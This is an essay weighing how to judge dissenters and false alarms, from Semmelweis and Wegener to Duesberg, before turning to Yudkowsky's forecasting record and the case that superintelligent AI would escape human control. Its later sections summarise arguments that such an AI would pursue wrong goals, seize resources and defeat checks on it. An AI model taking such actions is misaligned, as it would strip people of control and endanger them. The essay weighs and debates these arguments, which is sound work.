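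The share of alarms that are false may be higher than one in 22, because the definition counts an alarm as false only if a regulator acted on it and later evidence shows with at least 67% confidence that the danger wasn't real. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism doesn't count, because no authority restricted the vaccine. But anyone judging the people who raise alarms would call that claim false, since large studies found no link. It frightened parents in Britain, and they had fewer children vaccinated.

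Hansen and Tickner's list of cases contains 28 real risks, four false alarms, 32 undecided cases and 11 alarms on which no regulator acted. In another 13, critics had considered only part of the risk, or removing one risk would have created another. Among the real risks and false alarms alone, one alarm in eight was false. Counting all 11 alarms on which no regulator acted as false too raises the share to 35%, which is too high, because those 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that injured many women.

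The 88 cases also include only alarms that somebody had already called false, so they are not a sample of all alarms. The review is better evidence that critics of regulation are too quick to call alarms false. Hansen and Tickner favour precaution and conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their chapter is part of the series *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, whose first volume covered only warnings that authorities had ignored.

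One of the four false alarms came from the experts. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. The outbreak fitted three popular theories about when flu epidemics return. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population, and 40 million Americans got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came and the vaccine caused some deaths. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but according to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. That member gave better advice than the majority, although Hansen and Tickner think the decision was reasonable given what scientists knew.

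*The Global Warming Alarm* (2011), an unpublished manuscript by Green and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong, gives the opposite picture. Green and Armstrong searched the literature and asked experts for past alarms that resembled the one about global warming. They received 71 suggestions and kept the 26 in which experts, politicians and the media had all backed a forecast that human effects on the environment would cause catastrophe, and people had called for strong action. They judged that none of the forecasts was accurate. Governments acted in 23 of the cases, and Green and Armstrong judged that the action did harm in 20.

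Andrew Gelman, a statistician, knew two of the 26 cases well. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he liked the general approach but disputed much of the scoring. Green and Armstrong scored the warning about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, as wrong in direction. Taken literally, that score means radon at home prevents lung cancer. Gelman's co-author on radon research would have scored the forecast as accurate, and Hansen and Tickner list radon as a real risk. Commenters on Gelman's blog point out that Armstrong had offered Al Gore a bet and was an expert for the Heartland Institute, which campaigns against climate policy.

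Scoring alarms by whether the catastrophe happened also penalises warnings that lead people to prevent it. Hansen and Tickner count damage to the ozone layer as a real risk. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, so the worst forecasts never came true.

The sociologist Allan Mazur chose his cases more neutrally. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he took 31 controversies over health risks between 1948 and 1971 from a list another researcher published in 1977, before the outcome of many was clear. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken.

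| Study | Which alarms | How many were false |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner | 88 that someone had already called false | 4, with 28 real and 56 in neither group |
| Green | 26 that resembled the alarm about global warming | All 26 |
| Mazur, as reviewed in Resources | 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971 | 13 |

Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was true. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were right more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were right more often than those that arrived when the news was already full of other scares. The amount of hype did not predict whether a warning was true. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about the pesticide DDT, would have looked unpromising on the first two signs. She had some scientific training but wrote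 as a journalist and citizen, and her readers had recently heard a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. She was right that DDT harmed wildlife, so Mazur's signs can mislead in individual cases.

Mazur's 42% is the most useful of these figures, but it is a poor base rate for lone dissenters. Scientists or officials backed many of the alarms, and an alarm that nearly all the experts reject is presumably less likely to be true. Most of the alarms also concerned limited harms. Gelman makes this point about radon, which causes several thousand deaths a year in the United States but could never threaten a whole country. Predictions of human extinction have no usable base rate, because although every past one has been false, nobody would be alive to record a true one.

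### What newcomers contribute

Outsiders have a better-documented record of solving problems than of raising alarms. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) opens with a famous success. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with a clock that kept accurate time on a ship.

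Jeppesen and Lakhani studied a modern version of this prize. InnoCentive is a website where companies post scientific problems that their own laboratories have failed to solve, and anyone can submit a solution. The study covered 166 problems from 26 companies, and people outside those companies solved 49 of them. One company couldn't explain a result in its toxicology research, even after consulting specialists, until a protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in crystallography.

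Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed people who had submitted solutions, asking how far each problem lay from the person's own expertise, from 1 (inside the field) to 7 (outside it). They received 320 usable replies. Each additional point raised the odds of winning by about 3.3%. This effect is small and rests on replies from only 39 winners, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams.

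Most of these people were not amateurs either. Of those surveyed, 65% had a PhD, and their average distance from the problem was 2.9 on a scale where 4 meant the boundary of their field. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that people much further away would do worse, but such people had probably chosen not to enter. Most entries also failed. The average problem attracted about ten entries, or roughly 1,640 in total, and 75 of them won, a little under 5%.

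In the InnoCentive results, people helped experts with problems the experts admitted they couldn't solve, whereas a dissenter tells experts that something they believe is false. Scientists at the companies also judged the entries without knowing who had sent them, and they could tell whether a solution met the stated requirements. There is no test like that for the claim that AI will or won't kill everyone.

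*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) comes closer to measuring resistance to new ideas. It compares the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with similar specialities whose eminent scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the speciality, while other scientists published 8.6% more on average. The increase came largely from people who had not worked in the speciality before. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

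Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their control of money or journals to keep people out. The prospect of challenging a famous scientist seems to have been enough to discourage them. Fewer newcomers arrived where a star's former collaborators still influenced grants and publication. So an expert consensus may look firmer than it is, because some people who would have questioned it worked on something else.

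This gives contrarians only modest support. The newcomers were trained scientists from other areas of biology and medicine, and a highly cited paper isn't necessarily correct. The researchers also warn against applying their results to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics or particle physics. They add that earlier studies found little evidence for the common belief that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas.

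### Handwashing and vitamin C

Counts like these are of little use for recognising a correct dissenter at the time. Individual cases can help, especially when a dissenter who was right faced a similar situation to one who was wrong.

Ignaz Semmelweis was a doctor in the maternity department of Vienna's general hospital, so he was an insider. In one of the department's two clinics, where medical students trained, about 10% of mothers died in the early 1840s, mostly of childbed fever, compared with about 4% in the other, where midwives trained. In 1847 a colleague died of a similar illness after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying something from corpses to the mothers, and in May he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate in their clinic fell from 18% in April to just over 1% in July.

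Death rates had gone up and down before, so a few good months could have been luck. But the rate stayed low throughout 1848, when the two clinics had nearly equal death rates. Any other hospital could have tried Semmelweis's method for the price of some chlorine, so even a doctor who thought he had only a 10% chance of being right had good reason to test it, as with the warning about the dam in the earlier section.

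Semmelweis made himself easy to dismiss. He didn't publish his full account until 1861, and he called doctors who disagreed murderers. He also claimed that decaying animal matter caused every case of childbed fever, which seemed too simple to doctors who had seen the disease in many circumstances. Nobody yet knew that bacteria were responsible. Some of his critics' objections to his theory were sound, but they didn't justify ignoring his results.

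In 1976 Linus Pauling, the chemist who promoted vitamin C, and Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, reported that 100 dying cancer patients who took large doses of the vitamin had survived about four times as long as 1,000 similar patients who had not. But Cameron had chosen whom to treat, and the comparison patients came from old hospital records. If he tended to start treatment at an earlier stage of the disease, his patients would have lived longer even if the vitamin did nothing.

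The Mayo Clinic ran two trials that avoided this problem by randomly assigning patients to vitamin C or a placebo. Neither trial, published in 1979 and 1985, found any benefit. Pauling objected to the first because most of the patients had already had chemotherapy, which he thought had weakened their immune systems. When the second trial used patients who hadn't, he objected that the doctors had stopped the vitamin too soon. Either objection could have been right, but together they made his claim much harder to test. Later trials found that taking vitamin C regularly makes colds slightly shorter but doesn't prevent them in most people.

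A reader could reasonably have been curious about Pauling's claim in 1976, but had good reason to reject it by 1985. Pauling had two Nobel Prizes and was by far the more eminent of the two men, but his expertise was in chemistry, and the weakness in his case was in the design of medical studies.

### Continental drift and the cause of AIDS

Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist trained in astronomy, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. He came from a field close to geology, and some of his evidence drew on his expertise in past climates. Rocks and fossils matched on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and glaciers had left marks in places that are now tropical.

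Most geologists rejected Wegener's idea of continental drift, particularly in the United States. He had suggested that the Earth's rotation and the pull of the Sun and Moon moved the continents, but the physicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also relied on faulty measurements that had Greenland moving more than ten metres a year, hundreds of times too fast.

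But the main rival explanation had an equally serious problem. Many geologists thought that land bridges had once connected the continents and later sunk into the sea. Gravity measurements already suggested that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a land bridge would have been too light to sink. Someone who compared both theories in the 1920s should have thought drift quite possible and suspended judgement about its cause. The geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a better mechanism, slow currents in the hot rock beneath the crust, before Wegener died in 1930. The decisive evidence came from the sea floor in the 1960s.

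Peter Duesberg also pointed to gaps in an accepted explanation. In 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless and could not cause AIDS, because it infected few of the body's immune cells and years passed between infection and illness. He later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and AZT, an early treatment for the disease. Duesberg was an insider, a leading expert on retroviruses (the family of viruses that includes HIV) and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences.

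Duesberg's questions about how HIV did its damage were reasonable in 1987, when nobody could fully answer them. But doctors had already seen AIDS in people who had received infected blood and did not use drugs. In a 1995 British study of haemophiliacs, all of whom depended on blood products, the death rate among those with severe haemophilia was about ten times as high for people with HIV as for people without it. Duesberg kept his view even after combinations of antiviral drugs sharply reduced deaths from 1996 onward.

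Duesberg's dissent on HIV had terrible consequences in South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki put him on an advisory panel in 2000 and the government was slow to provide treatment. Harvard researchers later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths. A contributor to RealClimate (2014), a blog run by climate scientists, cites Duesberg and Kary Mullis, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who shared his doubts about HIV, to show that a theory can be correct even if some eminent scientists reject it.

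Wegener couldn't say what moved the continents, and in 1987 virologists couldn't say exactly how HIV destroyed the immune system. In both cases, the evidence for the effect was stronger than any explanation of its mechanism. The lack of a full explanation misled most geologists about continental drift and Duesberg about HIV.

### Famine and airborne infection

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Ehrlich knew how animal populations outgrow their food supply, but his forecast depended on how much food farmers could grow, which is a subject for agricultural scientists and economists. Many officials and scientists also feared large famines, so he wasn't a lone warner.

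Some of the evidence against Ehrlich was already available, though he could not have known how the next decade would go. Plant breeders had developed wheat that produced much larger harvests, and Mexico had grown it for years. India's wheat crop rose by more than 40% in the year his book came out. There were serious famines in the 1970s, but they killed a few million people, and food production grew faster than the world's population.

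The economist Julian Simon disputed Ehrlich's wider claim that the world was running out of resources. In 1980 they bet on the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals, and Simon won because all five had fallen by 1990. Later calculations showed that Ehrlich would have won over most ten-year periods of the twentieth century. The success of a single prediction can depend heavily on its starting date, yet people still cite this bet as proof that Simon understood the world better.

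The scientists who argued in 2020 that COVID-19 spread through the air also came from neighbouring fields. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization told the public that the disease was not airborne. It thought the virus travelled mainly in droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two. Lidia Morawska, a physicist, and Linsey Marr, an engineer, studied how particles behave in air and knew that droplets much larger than the official guidance allowed for could stay aloft. In July, 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to take airborne spread seriously.

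The evidence that COVID-19 spread through the air was incomplete but hard to explain any other way. At a choir practice in Washington state in March 2020, 61 people sang together for two and a half hours, and 53 of them caught the disease, including the person who probably brought it. Few could have been within range of that person's falling droplets. Some doctors objected that COVID-19 spread less easily than measles, which everyone accepted was airborne, but an airborne disease can be less contagious than measles. The World Health Organization stated clearly in 2021 that the virus could spread through the air.

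Here the dissenters' expertise covered the step in dispute. Doctors knew more about infections, but how droplets move is a physics problem. Hanson recommends looking for conflicts like this one, between the agreed results of two fields. Opening windows also cost little, so authorities could have acted before they were sure.

### What separated right from wrong

| Dissenter | Place in the field | Outcome |
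|---|---|---|
| Semmelweis | Insider | Right about handwashing, partly wrong about the cause |
| Wegener | Next field (meteorology) | Right about drift, wrong about what drives it |
| Aerosol scientists | Next field (physics and engineering) | Right |
| Pauling | Next field (chemistry) | Wrong about cancer, mostly wrong about colds |
| Duesberg | Insider | Wrong |
| Ehrlich | Next field (ecology) | Wrong about famine |

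All of these people had scientific training. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted early AI, was another expert from a different field. Harrison, the clockmaker, is the only full outsider among this section's successes, and he could prove his case by sending a clock to sea. History is therefore much more encouraging for qualified people who disagree with a neighbouring field than for people with no relevant training.

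The clearest difference between the dissenters who were right and those who were wrong is what happened when better evidence arrived. Results from Semmelweis's clinic and from the sea floor supported Semmelweis and Wegener, while trials of vitamin C and studies of haemophiliacs went against Pauling and Duesberg, who explained the results away. This difference helps only after someone has done the tests. Before then, the best sign was whether the dissenter knew the subject on which the argument most depended. Morawska and Marr knew it and Ehrlich didn't, but Duesberg also knew it and was still wrong. Neither eminence nor good manners separated the two groups, and Pauling and Duesberg were more eminent than Semmelweis or Wegener.

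It also helped to separate a dissenter's observation from their explanation for it. Semmelweis and Wegener were both right about what happened but wrong about why, and critics who refuted their explanations too often thought they had refuted the observations too.

Six cases are too few to support much confidence in lessons drawn from them. Suppose all three dissenters who were right had some feature and the three who were wrong lacked it. A standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group. It gives an 80% chance that a correct dissenter has the feature (4 in 5) and a 20% chance that a mistaken one does (1 in 5), so the likelihood ratio is only 4. Even with this perfect pattern, having the feature would raise a dissenter's chance of being right from 5% to about 17%. The true ratio is probably lower, because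 anyone looking back at six cases can find some feature that fits, and these cases are famous partly because they make good stories.

### The Cassandra coefficient

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, two former White House security officials, tried to turn such stories into a method in *Warnings* (2017). They named the method after Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. Clarke was a Cassandra himself, having warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. Most of the book's Cassandras are experts, like the engineers who warned that rubber seals could destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*.

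The "Cassandra coefficient" has 24 criteria under four headings. According to IBM's summary, the user rates each criterion high, medium, low or absent, then judges each heading as a whole.

- The warning. Is there something people could do about it? Has anything like it happened before, or do people suffer from what Clarke calls "initial occurrence syndrome"? Is it too big to take in, or does it sound outlandish? Do experts wrongly agree that there is no problem?
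- The decision makers. Does anyone clearly have responsibility? Do they have other priorities, lack courage, settle for half-measures or find the subject too complex?
- The warner. Is this person a proven technical expert who relies on data, questions accepted views and feels personally responsible? The criteria also include anxiety and an off-putting personality.
- The critics. Do they lack expertise, or have a professional stake in the accepted view? Do they demand more certainty than the evidence can provide, or say that now is not the time?

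Many of the questions in Clarke and Eddy's template concern whether people will ignore a warning rather than whether it is true. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, they discuss the template in terms of what causes people to ignore an expert. An outlandish warning from an unpleasant person is easy to ignore, but false warnings are often outlandish too, and plenty of unpleasant people are wrong. The criterion about experts who wrongly agree is circular, because someone using the template can't know that the experts are wrong without already knowing that the warning is right.

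Clarke suggested another sign in a talk at MIT. According to MIT News, he said that real Cassandras give their data to other experts and challenge them to find a mistake, and nobody can. Willingness to be tested is a good sign, but the warner shouldn't judge the result, since Duesberg also thought that nobody had refuted him.

Peter McCluskey, a professional investor, tested the coefficient on one of the book's own successes, the Bernard Madoff case, in a review on his blog, Bayesian Investor. Madoff ran a fraud that paid earlier investors with later investors' money until it collapsed in 2008. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, had repeatedly warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission about it. McCluskey judged whether each of the 24 criteria supported the warning. His answers follow, grouped under the book's headings.

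| Heading | Supports the warning | Does not | Unclear | McCluskey's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning | 1 | 2 | 3 | Low |
| The decision makers | 3 | 2 | 2 | Moderate |
| The warner | 5 | 1 | 1 | High |
| The critics | 1 | 3 | 0 | Low |

Markopolos scored well as a warner, but the book's criteria for a neglected warning counted against him because financial fraud was neither new nor unimaginable and many experts already suspected Madoff. McCluskey concluded that the method would have given a true warning "somewhat low priority". He even marked as doubtful one of the criteria that supported the warning, that the subject was too complex for the regulators. He thinks they could have caught Madoff without following the complex reasoning, by noticing how many experts disbelieved Madoff.

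McCluskey suspects that Clarke and Eddy would have scored some criteria differently. If so, careful users can disagree about a case even when they know its outcome, and they would probably disagree more about a current one. He considered applying the method to several other warnings, including a joke warning about dihydrogen monoxide (water), but expected to answer "maybe" for each.

McCluskey also complains, more generally, that Clarke and Eddy praise Cassandras for relying on data but mostly rely on anecdotes themselves. One chapter describes a person who correctly predicted that Citigroup would nearly collapse in 2008. McCluskey, whose work is largely choosing companies to invest in, says that thousands of similarly competent people warn about particular companies. He ignores most of them because the correct warnings look too much like the mistaken ones. Before the 2011 tsunami in Japan,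 several people warned that the country's defences were too low, and the owners of one nuclear plant listened. The only difference McCluskey could find in the book was that the person they listened to seemed more confident, or perhaps louder. The book gives little space to failures such as *The Population Bomb*, so it can't show how many false warnings would also have scored well.

Clarke and Eddy also apply their ideas to Yudkowsky. In a GeekWire article based on the book, they describe him as divisive and ask whether he is "a modern-day Cassandra", but they don't give him a score. McCluskey thinks the book explains Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well, apart from two substantial mistakes. The first is its claim that nearly every expert expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, within seventy years. McCluskey puts the share at less than half. The second is its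 description of Yudkowsky as relying on checks and balances to control a superintelligence. McCluskey compares this to mice trying to control humans by creating checks and balances among the humans.

Any prediction of the end of the world, including Yudkowsky's, would rate highly for being unprecedented, enormous and outlandish. The criteria that could set him apart are proven expertise and reliance on data, which a reader can judge only from his record.

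## Eliezer Yudkowsky's record as a contrarian

Yudkowsky's record goes back to the 1990s. He has no degree and has never held an academic post. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he has spent most of the time since then warning that powerful AI would end in disaster. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky wanted none of these results, but they show that people in the industry valued his ideas long before the public had heard of them.

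Yudkowsky is a contrarian even among people who share his worry. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalls that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, put the chance of AI killing the reporter at 99.5%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander writes that he once asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than safety groups with more prestigious staff, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander adds that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused.

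So his record has to support near-certainty, which is much harder than supporting concern. A 99.5% chance is odds of 199 to 1. A reader who starts at 5% would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 3,800 to reach 99.5%.

### Garfinkel's six complaints

In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and could only hope to "die with dignity". The post frightened many readers. Two months later Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, advised them in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) not to defer to Yudkowsky any more than to other smart people who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel took the danger seriously. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent, and he thought some people made too much of Yudkowsky's lack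 of credentials. But he listed six things that made him trust Yudkowsky's risk estimates less.

The oldest of these predictions concerns nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought someone would almost certainly use it to destroy the world unless superintelligence came first. His institute began as an attempt to build one in time. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, treats 2010 as Yudkowsky's deadline for the end of humanity. That exaggerates a little, because the date was for the technology. The technology had not arrived by then.

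Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time. One defender compared the complaint to digging up somebody's school essays, and Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky had thought hard about the early forecast and founded an organisation because of it. That forecast also has the same form as his present one, in which a new technology kills everyone soon.

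Garfinkel's next example is Yudkowsky's belief that his own small team could build a transhuman AI "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute began designing a programming language for this, called Flare, and promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could, but little came of it. Defenders point out that Yudkowsky called the forecast "only a guess" and warned that it depended on funding. Youth explains only part of this mistake, because around 2005 he still thought that a handful of brilliant people with the right theory might be enough.

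The same belief is central to Garfinkel's third example, Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky, by then 29, usually pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would find some deep insight and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and the AI would soon surpass humanity. The team would not need much computing power. Hanson thought progress would depend far more on computing power and the gradual accumulation of knowledge.

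Yudkowsky's reasons were that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte, that the brain did not look especially complicated to him, and that a fairly small change in design seemed to separate humans from chimpanzees, who do no science. Garfinkel answers that a short program may still need enormous computing power to run, and this has proved true of modern language models. The code that trains one is short compared with most commercial software, but companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the machines that run it.

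Garfinkel makes the forecast sound even more extreme than it was by reporting that Yudkowsky thought output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude, or a hundred billion billion times, in little more than a week. In the actual reply, given in a footnote, Yudkowsky said the figure didn't sound right except at the very end, after some years of building up and a further hundredfold to millionfold improvement.

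Hanson was wrong about some things too. He praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel also concedes that some of Yudkowsky's other views in the debate were more reasonable than Hanson's. And part of the basement story has come closer to reality since 2022, because AI now speeds up AI research, as METR's estimates for Anthropic suggest. But Hanson was closer to the truth about what drives progress, since this is happening over months and years in very large companies, none of them far ahead of the others.

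The fourth complaint is that Yudkowsky treated early arguments for AI risk as almost decisive. He recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the arguments of that time had large gaps and relied on a sudden takeoff. In a 2016 exchange with Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky listed rapid gains in capability as one of three premises. A defender replied that it hardly matters whether an AI takes a week or a year to go from human level to far beyond it, since people would be helpless either way. That is plausible for those timescales but less so for a decade, during which people could watch weaker systems misbehave and learn from it.

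Garfinkel's fifth example, "coherence arguments", is more technical. These arguments start from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's proof that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules of consistency acts as if they were maximising the expected value of something. People who break the rules can be led into a guaranteed loss. For instance, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but less money. Yudkowsky inferred that a highly capable AI would avoid such losses and therefore appear to pursue some goal single-mindedly.

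Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the theorem rules out almost nothing. Any behaviour, even a robot's random twitching, maximises *some* measure, such as one that gives top marks to exactly those twitches. So the theorem can't show that an AI will have the kind of goal that leads it to seize resources. Defenders say Yudkowsky never relied on the theorem alone, and that competition will favour AI systems that pursue goals efficiently. This argument is better, but it is economic and lacks the certainty of a mathematical proof. Garfinkel admits that the example counts only for readers who accept Shah's objection.

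Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account. A defender answered that Yudkowsky has disowned his early work many times, and can hardly apologise for later views that he still holds. In a dialogue from 2021, Yudkowsky mocks "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected a nanotechnology war before 2015, though he adds that the young man was at least plainly wrong, in a way he could notice. This does not answer Garfinkel's narrower point. He wanted an account of what the nanotechnology scare had taught Yudkowsky about forecasting extinction, and nobody in the discussion could produce much of one.

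### Original ideas and reliable numbers

Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says that a full review would reflect better on Yudkowsky. He also estimates a roughly 50% chance that he will have to correct something. He defends choosing the worst cases on the grounds that Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes.

The list is selective, which limits what it can prove. If two people each made 40 bold predictions, and one got 30 right and the other 10, a critic could find half a dozen embarrassing misses by either. The list can still refute the claim that Yudkowsky has special foresight about dates, and it can draw attention to a possible habit of expecting the end of the world too confidently.

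In the best-known reply, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who do original work, and that researchers with spotless records have mostly never made a big claim. Because of hindsight, people forget how hard it was to come up with the arguments for AI risk. Ngo would give Yudkowsky's general direction more weight than almost anyone else's, while allowing for his overconfidence.

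Garfinkel did not dispute Yudkowsky's originality. He answered that you should not necessarily adopt the probabilities of an unusually innovative thinker, and that by 2022 his readers already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance was nearer 5% or 99%.

Ngo doubted that such differences change many decisions. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the ideas behind a research project and Ngo is 10% sure. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then give the result 30% of the weight and his own estimate 70%. The combined estimate is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%, which only doubles the value of the project. Another commenter replied that some decisions are far more sensitive. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it matters in half of them, so the same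 work is worth 5,000 times as much.

Garfinkel's distinction matters more to a layperson than Ngo's defence does. A researcher choosing what to study can benefit from a brilliant thinker whose hypotheses are often wrong, but a layperson deciding how worried to be needs an estimate of the risk, and a person's originality isn't evidence that their estimates are right.

### The Olympiad bet

The clearest test of Yudkowsky's forecasting came from a disagreement with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Christiano is also worried about AI, and in 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, but he expects smoother progress than Yudkowsky does. In late 2021 the two looked for a question on which their forecasts differed and which would be answered before it was too late to matter. They chose whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by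 2025.

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8%. Yudkowsky put it at "at least 16%", and since he never raised the number, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%. They staked credibility rather than money. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

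Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so by Bayes' rule the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. A reader who trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, and a reader who trusted Christiano three times as much should still favour Christiano, by 3 to 2. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky stood to gain more than he could lose because he had given a higher probability than Christiano to an outcome they both thought unlikely.

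Even a factor of two may be too much. Christiano noted that neither man had thought carefully about the question, and that people could reasonably change their minds very little. One commenter suggested a factor of only 1.05. Christiano also thought the bet revealed little about deep facts about intelligence, since it mainly tested a hunch about a field he had never worked in. But he had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

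Yudkowsky's 16% was also about twice the probability that experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave to the same result, and about seven times the superforecasters' figure. But he still thought it probably wouldn't happen. His forecast also didn't bear directly on extinction. Even if it had, a reader would need about twelve independent successes like it to go from a 5% to a 99.5% probability of extinction.

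Nobody can assemble twelve such predictions, because Yudkowsky makes few of them. He has called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". Christiano wanted to find something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could risk more, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky did list events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the end, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single model. None of these has happened, but none was expected by now.

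### Zombies, boxes and a bomb

Other critics have judged Yudkowsky on subjects they know better than AI. In August 2023, the blogger who later wrote *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* published *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*. The post uses three examples from philosophy to argue that readers should stop trusting him on other subjects. This resembles Yudkowsky's own proposal to judge contrarians by their answers to other questions.

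Two of the examples concern consciousness. Yudkowsky is very confident that most animals, even fairly clever ones, have no experiences, although many scientists who study animal minds disagree. He also rejects the possibility of philosophical zombies because, he argues, it would mean that consciousness has no physical effects. A zombie would write books about its inner life without having one, so our own books about consciousness would have nothing to do with consciousness either. David Chalmers replied in 2008 that the zombie argument doesn't require this, because consciousness might affect our physical world while something else produces the same effects in the zombie world.

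The other example is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. Under this theory, you choose as if you were setting the result of your decision process everywhere it occurs, including in the mind of anyone who predicts you. Its supporters often cite Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. People who follow the theory leave the $1,000 and nearly always get the million.

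The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a harsher case. You must take one of two open boxes. The right one costs $100. The left one is free, but it contains a bomb that you can see and that will certainly kill you. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it predicted you would take the right box. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box. Critics find this absurd. Defenders answer that someone with this policy will almost never face a bomb and will save $100 nearly every time, so the policy is good even though it kills them in this case.

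Yudkowsky objected to the post attacking his reliability before it refuted any of his views. His defenders can also say that his conclusions are less eccentric than his tone. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about a quarter thought zombies were possible and about half thought they weren't. Soares and a co-author published part of the case for functional decision theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's most respected journals.

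These replies are a better defence of Yudkowsky's views than of his certainty. On each question, many people who have studied it for decades disagree with him, yet he seems to consider it settled. That is a reason to move his 99.5% towards other people's estimates. It is very weak evidence about AI itself, because the case that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on whether pigs have feelings or on what to do in the bomb case.

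### The book and its critics

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their fullest public case, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In *The Problem*, a MIRI document written separately from the book, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be wrong, and that building such a system would be lethal. They add that governments could still prevent this outcome with sufficiently aggressive policies.

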